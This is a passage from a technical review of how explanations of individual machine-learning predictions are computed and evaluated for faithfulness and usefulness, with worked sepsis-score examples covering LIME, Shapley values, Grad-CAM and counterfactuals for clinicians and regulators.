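# Faithfulness and usefulness in explanations of individual AI predictions for clinicians and regulators

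## Explanations of single predictions and the two questions asked of them

Machine learning models score hospital patients for risk, read medical images and decide loan applications, and many are too complex for a person to follow from input to output. A local explanation is an account of why such a model gave a particular output for a single input, such as why it gave a patient a high risk score or refused an applicant a loan. People can ask whether the explanation describes what the model did, and whether those who see it make better decisions than those who see the prediction alone. An explanation can do well on one question and badly on the other, so each needs its own test.

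A sepsis alert at the University of California San Diego is a typical case. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment is very important. Every hour, the hospital's neural network, COMPOSER, uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications to calculate a risk score for the onset of sepsis within the next four hours. If the score is above a threshold when an emergency department nurse opens the patient's chart, an alert appears with the model's "top reasons", the inputs that contributed most to the score. The nurse can respond that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports about 235 alerts a month, with nurses choosing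 to notify a doctor in more than half of them. Nurses have cause to look at the reasons, since only about one in five of the model's positive predictions at this threshold had been correct in earlier testing.

In the five months after the launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with 11.4% projected statistically from the earlier period. The comparison had no control group from the same months. Every alert also came with reasons, so the comparison cannot show whether the reasons themselves contributed anything. It is also unclear how well the reasons describe the network. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, observed that temperature, white blood cell count and heart rate were among the top contributors, as a doctor would expect. This makes the reasons look sensible but does not show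 that the network relied on them.

### Kinds and forms of explanation

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across all patients. For example, *Accuracy is not enough*, a paper on sepsis risk in the emergency department, ranks a positive blood culture, oxygen saturation and procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection) as the most important variables in its model. This ranking helps someone judge the model, but a local explanation is needed to show why one patient, whose blood culture may not be back yet, scored high this morning.

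The model in that paper is an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each variable and adds them up, so a reader can see each variable's contribution directly. Like short decision trees and linear scores, it is an interpretable-by-design model, meaning that its computation is simple enough to serve as its explanation. Reading a model this way can reveal mistakes. For example, the paper lists survival at 28 days among the variables that contributed significantly, but nobody can know this while the patient is still in the emergency department.

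Most neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees do not allow such a reading, so their developers use post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training. For example, *Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes a sepsis model built into a hospital's record system and explained with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, much as game theory divides a payoff among players.

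The label "interpretable by design" is also a claim that needs verifying, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts in a language model. Researchers first took these weights for a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) still lists them among the intrinsically interpretable parts of a model. The check is quick for a linear score with six terms, because anyone can read the arithmetic, but for attention it is a research question.

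Local explanations come in several forms. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed nurses and physicians three of them for a neural network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours:

- A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution, measured against a baseline, here the median of 100 patients from the training data. In one example, the oxygen concentration delivered to the patient about 26 hours after admission raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the other inputs did on average.
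- A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. With a lower heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen concentration and a higher blood pressure, the same patient would have dropped out of the top 5% of risk.
- A rule gives conditions that are enough to fix the output. With lactate, oxygen, breathing rate and heart rate all above certain values, the patient would very probably have stayed in the top 5% whatever the other inputs were.

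For images, a feature attribution is usually a heatmap that colours the regions with the most influence on the prediction. Other systems show similar cases, such as earlier scans. A written rationale gives reasons in prose, and often comes from a separate text generator trained on explanations people wrote.

### What the terms mean

Jacovi and Goldberg use that text generator to distinguish two properties that many papers had conflated. Faithfulness, sometimes called fidelity, is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a given input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A generator that imitates human explanations will produce plausible text, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing the two properties is dangerous. If a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend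 and believes the accompanying explanation is the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The argument is strong for opaque models but weaker for transparent ones. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), describes a check that uses a transparent model. Researchers run the explanation method on a model such as a small decision tree and compare the resulting explanations with the tree's known rules.

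Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means that one can always find an input on which the two disagree. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can observe it only through proxies, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

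Authors use "plausibility" in two slightly different senses, neither of which involves examining what the model did. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation was faithful, and therefore treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue. Lago and colleagues measure it as agreement with experts, for instance the overlap between a heatmap and the true outline of a tumour.

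An explanation's usefulness is how much it improves people's decisions beyond what the prediction alone does. Measuring it requires comparing people who get both with people who get only the prediction. Comparing them with people who get neither would attribute the prediction's effect to the explanation. Higher trust in the model does not count as usefulness, because people can trust a model more even when it is wrong.

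Simulatability, which lies between faithfulness and usefulness, is how well a person or another model can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest two ways to test it. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what change in the input would alter it. A good score suggests that the explanation carries real information about the model and that readers can use it, but a nurse who can predict every sepsis alarm may still not know which patients have sepsis.

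### Four combinations

Lago and colleagues show that an explanation can be faithful but implausible. Their example is a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights the background looks wrong to a radiologist, but it describes the model correctly. It is also useful, because it gives the radiologist good reason to disregard the output.

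A faithful explanation can still be useless. When Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed intensive-care staff for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, one senior nurse mentioned length of stay as a factor behind an alert. A model may well rely on this factor, but the nurse said everybody on the ward already knows that long stays bring complications, so accurately reporting that the model used it adds little to what staff would do anyway.

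Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate how an explanation can be unfaithful but useful with an imaginary system that classifies text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. When the system is right, it highlights random content words. When it is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they follow the system more often when it is right and perform better, although every highlight misrepresents the model. Even in less extreme cases, any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' results. The highlights in effect give users a confidence score, and an ordinary confidence score could have helped them as much without false statements about which words mattered.

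Finally, software could attach the same sentence about fever and a raised white cell count to every sepsis alert. The sentence would contain no information about the model, and it could not help a nurse tell true alarms from false ones because it would appear with both. It might do harm if it sounded medical enough to cause over-reliance, which means following the model when one's own judgement is better.

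### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify the ways of testing an explanation by who takes part and what they do. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants. A researcher computes a proxy for quality, for example by deleting the input with the highest attribution and recording how much the output changes. This takes few resources and is repeatable, but researchers must show that the proxy tracks something people need. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly when experiments with people have already validated the method, when the method is still in its infancy, or when such experiments would be unethical.

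Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, usually with lay participants. They might choose the better of two explanations, which measures plausibility, or do forward simulation. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task or part of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher records whether they catch more errors. This kind of evaluation costs the most and gives the most direct evidence. Gambetti and colleagues consider it the right choice for medicine and advise against relying on lay participants in that field.

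A study can recruit real clinicians and still not measure usefulness. Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians explanations of a real model's output. Participants rated their agreement that an explanation had increased their trust in the prediction on a scale from −2 to +2, and the averages were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. These ratings are self-reports, and participants had no false alarm to catch, because the model had flagged all five patients as high-risk and an expert had confirmed beforehand that they looked high-risk. The study is good evidence about what clinicians like and believe they understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the type of evaluation should match the claim, and a claim about better decisions needs an experiment in which decisions can go wrong. Such experiments are scarce in this field. *Artificial Intelligence Models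 for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis models in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported some form of explanation, but only a few that showed how it would change what clinicians do.

### At the bedside and in a regulator's review

A clinician deciding about a patient has very little time. The 14 doctors and nurses whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted short explanations that pointed to something they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure. Six of them put more trust in accurate predictions than in accurate explanations. When the interviewers showed them two methods that gave different factors for the same patient, the disagreement did not much bother them as long as the alert was right. This is reasonable, because a correct alert brings the clinician to the patient, and an examination can then find the cause. But the researchers deliberately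 chose cases in which the prediction was correct, so the interviews don't show how clinicians would react to conflicting factors behind a false alarm. Twelve of the 14 also said that agreement with their own thinking builds trust. This is a preference for plausibility, which an unfaithful explanation can satisfy. For clinicians, usefulness comes first, and faithfulness matters insofar as it helps them sort good alerts from bad ones.

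A regulator reviews a system that will decide thousands of cases, and can spend hours on a single explanation. A regulator who wants to find out whether a lending model relies on a forbidden characteristic needs a faithful explanation, even if loan officers perform well with an unfaithful one. Refused applicants need faithful explanations too. A US creditor has to state its principal reasons in an adverse action notice, and an applicant who gets reasons that do not match the model may spend a year correcting the wrong thing.

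Regulators of medical devices must also consider usefulness, because a device is supposed to help patients. Lago and colleagues propose testing explanations on stored data for consistency (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), plausibility and faithfulness, in that order, and involving clinicians only for the methods that pass. This saves clinicians' time, but it would also screen out the heatmap that highlights the background of the image, which fails on plausibility and is the one explanation that exposes the faulty classifier.

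One could also argue for asking less of explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that a system needs none if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied and validated it so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections; aircraft collision avoidance is one of their examples. On this view, the best next step for the San Diego alert would be the multicentre randomised trial that Boussina and colleagues call for, and the list of top reasons could wait. But a trial covers only the outcomes its designers thought to record. Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanation is needed when nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong, such as a form of discrimination that no one had considered. The San Diego study did not examine how the alert affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

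## How explanations are computed and where they depart from the model

Every method for explaining a single prediction requires choices, such as which altered versions of the patient's data to run through the model or which reference patient to compare with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed the methods that give each input a score and concluded that none is free of such assumptions. Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore both be computed correctly and still give readers opposite beliefs about the model.

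A made-up sepsis score, small enough to work out by hand, shows how this happens. It has three inputs, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. L is high lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. B is low blood pressure. W is "blood culture already ordered". The formula is:

score = 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.6BW

The last term counts only when B and W are both present. W is a shortcut because doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, so the model's prediction partly repeats the doctor's suspicion. A patient with all three findings scores 0.9. Removing the high lactate lowers the score to 0.7, while removing either the low blood pressure or the culture order lowers it to 0.3. The 0.6 comes from B and W jointly, so an explanation that gives one number per input has to choose how to divide it between them.

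### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any model without looking inside. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe the input in pieces that can be on or off, such as words in a text, patches of an image or ranges of a laboratory value.
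2. Make many altered copies by switching random pieces off, and run each copy through the model.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to the outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The last step fits the simple model g by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, where f is the original model and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance D. The width σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends.

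The choice of neighbourhood can make the explanation depart from the model. For the sepsis patient there are eight possible copies, from all findings on to all findings off, and D² is the number of findings switched off. If σ is very large, all eight copies count equally and the coefficients are 0.2 for L, 0.3 for B and 0.3 for W. If σ is very small, only copies with a single change matter, and the coefficients approach 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. For values in between, the coefficients of B and W are both 0.6/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which is about 0.44 when σ is 1. B's coefficient depends on σ because B affects the score only when W is present, and W is nearly always present close to the patient but absent half the time in the wide neighbourhood.

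The wide fit also gives the patient's own score as 0.75 instead of 0.9, because a sum of separate terms cannot reproduce an effect that needs two findings together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing that figure to the user. They also point out that some behaviour cannot be expressed in on/off pieces. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no set of image patches will explain the label.

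Theoretical work has found that LIME can miss important inputs even when the model being explained is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the average coefficients for a simplified LIME on tabular data. These were proportional to how strongly the model responds to each input, but some kernel widths made an important input disappear from the explanation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that, under different assumptions about the sampling, no width can cancel a coefficient, but the number of ranges into which LIME cuts each input can. In one example with ten inputs, going from four ranges to five for the same linear model and the same case brought every coefficient close to zero.

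Because the copies are random, repeated runs can also give different explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists this instability among five recurring problems, along with poor locality, poor fidelity, explanations that are hard to read, and long computing times. A larger sample gives steadier results but takes longer to compute, so fixing one problem can worsen another.

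LIME can still reveal a flaw in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation for one post highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, but anyone could confirm it by counting words in the data, without trusting LIME.

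### Shapley values: dividing the score among the inputs

Shapley values are the shares that SHAP, the game-theory method mentioned in the previous section, assigns to the inputs. Together they divide up the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's score. One starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to the patient's values one at a time, noting how much the score moves at each switch. The order matters, so the Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the standard formula for input i out of d inputs:

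φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of the group. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the group S comes before i. The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline score.

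The attributions depend on what the absent inputs are set to when computing v(S). With a baseline of (0,0,0), a patient with none of the findings, L adds 0.2 in any order. B adds 0.6 in the half of the orders where W comes before it and nothing in the other half, so B gets 0.3. W gets 0.3 by the same reasoning. With a baseline of (0,0,1), a patient without high lactate or low blood pressure for whom a doctor has ordered a culture, W no longer changes. The explanation therefore gives the shortcut, W, zero and B the full 0.6, even though the patient, the model and the score of 0.9 are the same.

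| Baseline (L, B, W) | High lactate | Low blood pressure | Culture ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Half (0, 0, 0), half (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

This can happen without anyone intending it, because the median training patient, which Brown and colleagues used as their baseline, looks like a sensible choice. On a ward where more than half the patients have a culture order and fewer than half have low blood pressure or high lactate, the median patient is (0,0,1). The more routinely doctors order cultures, the less an explanation of this kind will show that the model depends on them.

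All of the rows are calculated correctly. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) points out that Shapley values explain a prediction in contrast to the background data, so users should choose the background to fit the contrast they care about. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs to know why this patient scores higher than someone with no findings, while a nurse could reasonably ask why the patient scores higher than someone whose doctor was equally suspicious. If the display lists the contributions without the baseline, neither can tell which comparison was made.

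Even the way data are coded can change an explanation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a linear model that includes a person's sex. Against a baseline of all zeros, being male contributes 0 under one coding of sex and −10 under another, though the predictions are the same. Using the average person as the baseline removes this problem, but then height and weight get attributions of zero for anyone of average height and weight, however much the model uses them.

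Most software fills in absent inputs from many patients rather than a single reference patient. There are two ways to do this, and according to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), the choice changes the attributions in kind as well as in size. The marginal version draws the absent values from the data regardless of the fixed values, so it may run the model on combinations that no real patient has, where its output means little. The conditional version draws only from patients who share the fixed values. This keeps the combinations realistic but can give credit to inputs the model never uses. Suppose that fever always accompanied high lactate in the training data. The conditional version would split lactate's contribution equally between lactate and fever, even though the sepsis formula contains no temperature. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two versions agree only when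 the inputs are independent of each other, which vital signs and laboratory values seldom are.

With d inputs, the exact formula needs a value for each of 2^d groups of inputs, about a quadrillion for 50 inputs, so programs such as KernelSHAP estimate the answer from a sample of groups. More computation reduces the resulting error but not the dependence on the baseline, which is part of the definition.

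### Grad-CAM: heatmaps read from inside an image model

Grad-CAM explains convolutional networks, which detect patterns by passing small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where its pattern occurs. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes the calculation. The user picks a layer and computes the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "pneumonia", for each cell of each feature map. The gradient measures how much the score would change if the value in that cell changed slightly. Grad-CAM then averages the gradients within each map to get one weight per map, multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results. Software sets negative values to zero and stretches the grid over the original image.

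The first possible source of error is the layer the feature map comes from. The map shows what the network had detected by that point, but later layers may use only some of it. The gradients reflect how later layers use each location, but Grad-CAM averages them across the map and loses that spatial information. Suppose a map has two cells, both with the value 4, and the next layer multiplies the left cell by 1 and the right cell by 0. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 2 and highlights the right cell even though it had no effect on the score. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives values of 4 and 0.

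Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a realistic network. They permanently set some of its connections to zero, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not influence the output, and trained it on a large collection of photographs. The correct label was still among its top five predictions 87% of the time. They then made test images with two objects of the same class, one in the bottom 24% and one above it. Grad-CAM and several related methods highlighted much of the bottom part. A radiologist given such a heatmap would conclude that the model had used a region that could not affect its output.

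The researchers gave this network its blind region on purpose, so the experiment shows that the error can occur but not how common it is in clinical software. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights only locations that raised the class score, but only for networks that end in a single fully connected layer (one that combines all the cells in a weighted sum) and only when the heatmap is computed from the last convolutional layer. In networks that average each feature map before that final layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps and the problem does not arise. A hospital can check whether the guarantee applies by asking the vendor which architecture and layer produced a heatmap.

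### Counterfactuals: the nearest input with a different output

A counterfactual explanation comes from a search. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for an input x′ that makes the following quantity small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output, d measures how far x′ is from the real input x, and λ sets how strictly the output must match y′. Unlike an attribution, the result is easy to verify, because anyone who can run the model can enter x′ and see whether the output changes.

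The search result depends on the distance measure. Suppose the sepsis alert goes off at a score of 0.5, and removing either the low blood pressure or the culture order lowers the patient's score to 0.3. If distance is the number of inputs changed, the two changes tie and the software may report either. Wachter and colleagues prefer to scale each change by how much that input varies in the data, so that changing a highly variable input counts as a smaller change. If half of all patients have a culture order and a tenth have low blood pressure, scaling by the standard deviation gives a distance of 2 for changing the culture order and 3.3 for changing the blood pressure, so the search reports the culture order. But a designer might reasonably forbid changes to the culture order, since nobody can undo an order already placed. The explanation would then be "with normal blood pressure, there would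 have been no alert", which again leaves out the model's use of the culture order as a shortcut.

Each of these statements is true of the model, but neither is a full account. Lactate raised the score by 0.2 but appears in neither, because removing it alone would not have stopped the alert. A counterfactual also describes the model, not the patient's body. For example, a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure would stop this alert without treating the infection.

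### When methods disagree

Some explanations of the sepsis patient's prediction give as much weight to the culture order as to the low blood pressure, while others leave it out. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often such disagreements occur in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists did not mind differences in the raw numbers, which 24 of them considered incomparable across methods. They said that methods disagreed when the top features differed, or when the order or direction of those features did. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

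The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets and measured how much the explanations overlapped. For a network that classified news articles by topic, they compared each pair of methods on the 11 most important words. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of those words appeared in both lists at the same rank. COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants, has only seven inputs, but 10 of the 15 pairs ranked them in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods tended to disagree more with more inputs and more complex models.

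On images, agreement between methods varied widely. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both work with patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which both score individual pixels. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input, while SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

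Explanations that disagree may both be right, since they may answer different questions, as the rows of the sepsis table do, and methods that share an assumption can agree because they share its errors. In practice, users have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed such conflicts to people who work with these methods and asked how they would resolve them, in 86% of responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or said they did not know.

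Bedside clinicians reacted differently. In the interviews with 14 Australian critical care staff, Rahman and colleagues used a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning system. For each of two patients, staff saw the three factors that each of two explanation methods ranked highest. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that later set off the alarm first, while the other didn't include it in its three. For the second, both methods included the vital sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

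Participants explained why they tolerated such discrepancies when the alert was correct. Twelve said they would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient and weigh it with everything else they knew, and three observed that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision. Rahman and colleagues think the discrepancies even encouraged a healthy scepticism. But three participants warned that ambiguous factors cause confusion, and a senior doctor said of information out of context, "It is sufficient to make me less certain". Another preferred one of the methods because "it fits with my ground truth".

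That last response, though natural, selects for plausibility. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, calls it the wrong response to a disagreement because it uses a tool for auditing the model to confirm what the doctor already thought. The review advises consulting the validation data, reporting large discrepancies to the vendor and deferring to neither explanation. An explanation that matches the vital sign that set off the alarm agrees with what happened to the patient, but the model may have reached its correct prediction in another way.

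### An impossibility theorem

One might hope to avoid all this by choosing a single method with good mathematical properties and reading it carefully. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024, prove a limit on what such a reading can reveal. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

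- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a plain sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution is what it would be if its own function were the whole model.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, and their supporters often cite completeness as a reason to trust them.

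The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves near a patient's values, for instance whether the predicted risk would rise or fall if lactate were a little higher. It assumes that the input being explained varies continuously around the patient's value and that the baseline includes some values outside the small range of interest. It also assumes that the set of models under consideration can combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple pattern of joined straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

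Under these assumptions, a user who decides between two possible model behaviours from the attribution alone can do no better than random guessing in the worst case over the models. Whatever rule the user adopts, its true positive rate in that case cannot exceed its false positive rate.

An example with one input shows why. Suppose the risk score is 0.2 at a baseline lactate of 1 and 0.8 at the patient's lactate of 4. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.6, whether the risk curve is rising or falling at 4. The attribution therefore doesn't give the slope at 4, which is what the user asked about. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this construction to many inputs, proving that for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model in the set has both.

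The worst case may not be typical, so they also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the attributions could identify the direction in which an input should change and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

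The theorem still allows several ways to learn how a model behaves. Attributions recover the behaviour of linear models exactly. The plain gradient, which is not complete, is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Extra knowledge about the model or its training might also make an attribution reliable, though the experiments offer little support for this. The user can always test the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. This takes little computation for a small risk score but a lot for a large image model.

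The theorem also does not show that Shapley values incorrectly describe the gap between a patient and a baseline. It does not directly cover the sepsis score, whose inputs take only two values; the shortcut vanishes there only because of the baseline. The theorem does not address usefulness either, because it concerns only what a user can infer about the model.

### The case for models that need no separate explanation

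Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. In her example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, which makes it a poor basis for trusting either the explanation or the model in a decision about bail or treatment.

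Rudin disputes the objection that simple models predict less well. She argues that when each input has a clear meaning, as with laboratory values or credit records, simple and complex models often perform about equally after careful preparation of the data. Her best-known example is a list of a few rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the proprietary risk score behind the dataset that Krishna and colleagues used. She also argues that when many models fit the data equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She accepts that finding it can be computationally hard and can take more work from experts, and that companies have a commercial reason to keep their models secret. According to the radiology review, the claim that simple models sacrifice accuracy is increasingly contested.

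The sepsis score supports her view. Anyone who reads the formula can see, without choosing a neighbourhood or a baseline, that the culture order matters only together with low blood pressure. The earlier explanations were ambiguous only because they reduced the formula to one number per input. However, the arithmetic doesn't show that W is a shortcut, so interpreting the formula still takes a clinician who knows why doctors order blood cultures.

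Her case is harder to make for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin and others have therefore built networks with parts that people can interpret. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a part-prototype network, which compares patches of a new image with typical patches from the training images and adds up the similarity scores. A user can see that the network classified a bird as a certain species because its head resembled the head in a stored example.

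A person can follow the addition, but the similarity scores come from hidden layers that are as opaque as any other network's. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added noise too faint for people to notice and made a network give a high similarity score to a stored image of one bird's head and another bird's belly. In a second experiment, the scores depended on traces of image compression that a person would not see. The explanation "this looks like that" reported the network's score accurately but was misleading about what the score measured. Locating the matching patch also involves stretching a coarse grid over the image, as with Grad-CAM.

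Concept bottleneck models have a related weakness. Such a model first estimates named concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that the estimates can contain information about the final answer that is unrelated to the named concepts. For example, a bone spur score of 0.83 instead of 0.79 may encode such information, and the last stage of the model can learn to use it. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reported that the concept scores often did not depend on the part of the image where the concept was visible. That evidence comes partly from post hoc attributions, which have the weaknesses described above.

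Rudin's argument is strongest for short rule lists and points scores with named inputs, and these findings do not weaken it there, because such models have no hidden layer in which this mismatch could arise. A hospital using a prototype or concept model would have to test the readable part against the network's behaviour, just as it would test a heatmap.

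## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers usually have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies, change the model and check whether the explanation changes too, or train a model to rely on something they have chosen and check whether the explanation identifies it. These tests can give conflicting results even on a model as simple as the sepsis score from the previous section, 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.6BW, where L is high lactate, B is low blood pressure and W is a blood culture order.

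### Removing or keeping the named features

The most common tests remove the features that an explanation names and record what happens to the model's score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out two basic versions, which other researchers first proposed for text models. If x is the input, R is the set of named features and s is the model's score for the output being explained, then:

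comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the named features lowers the model's score a lot, so the model depended on them. Sufficiency is low when the named features alone keep the score close to its original value. Both tests work on a feature attribution once someone decides how many of its top features count as named.

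The sepsis patient has all three findings and a score of 0.9. Suppose that one explanation names only the low blood pressure (B) and another only the high lactate (L). Suppose also that removing a finding means setting it to 0. Removing B lowers the score by 0.6 and removing L lowers it by 0.2, so the explanation that names B does better on comprehensiveness. But keeping only B leaves a score of 0.1, the same as for a patient with no findings, because B has no effect without W. Keeping only L leaves 0.3, so the explanation that names L does better on sufficiency.

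| Named findings | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| L and B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B and W | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The two metrics still conflict when an explanation names more findings. Of the two pairs in the table, L and B do better on comprehensiveness, while B and W do better on sufficiency. The metrics conflict because they measure different properties of the same model, not because of measurement error. Most of the score requires low blood pressure, but low blood pressure alone produces none of it.

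Because the number of named features is arbitrary, researchers who work with images usually test a whole ranking. For a deletion curve, they start with the full image and remove pixels or patches from the highest-ranked down, recording the score at each step. For an insertion curve, they start with an empty or blurred image and restore the patches in the same order. A faithful ranking should give a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve. On the sepsis score, the ranking B, L, W gets the best possible result for deletion but the worst possible for insertion. Once B is removed, removing W doesn't change the score, so L should be removed next. During insertion, B adds nothing until W is restored.

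### Predicting how the score will change

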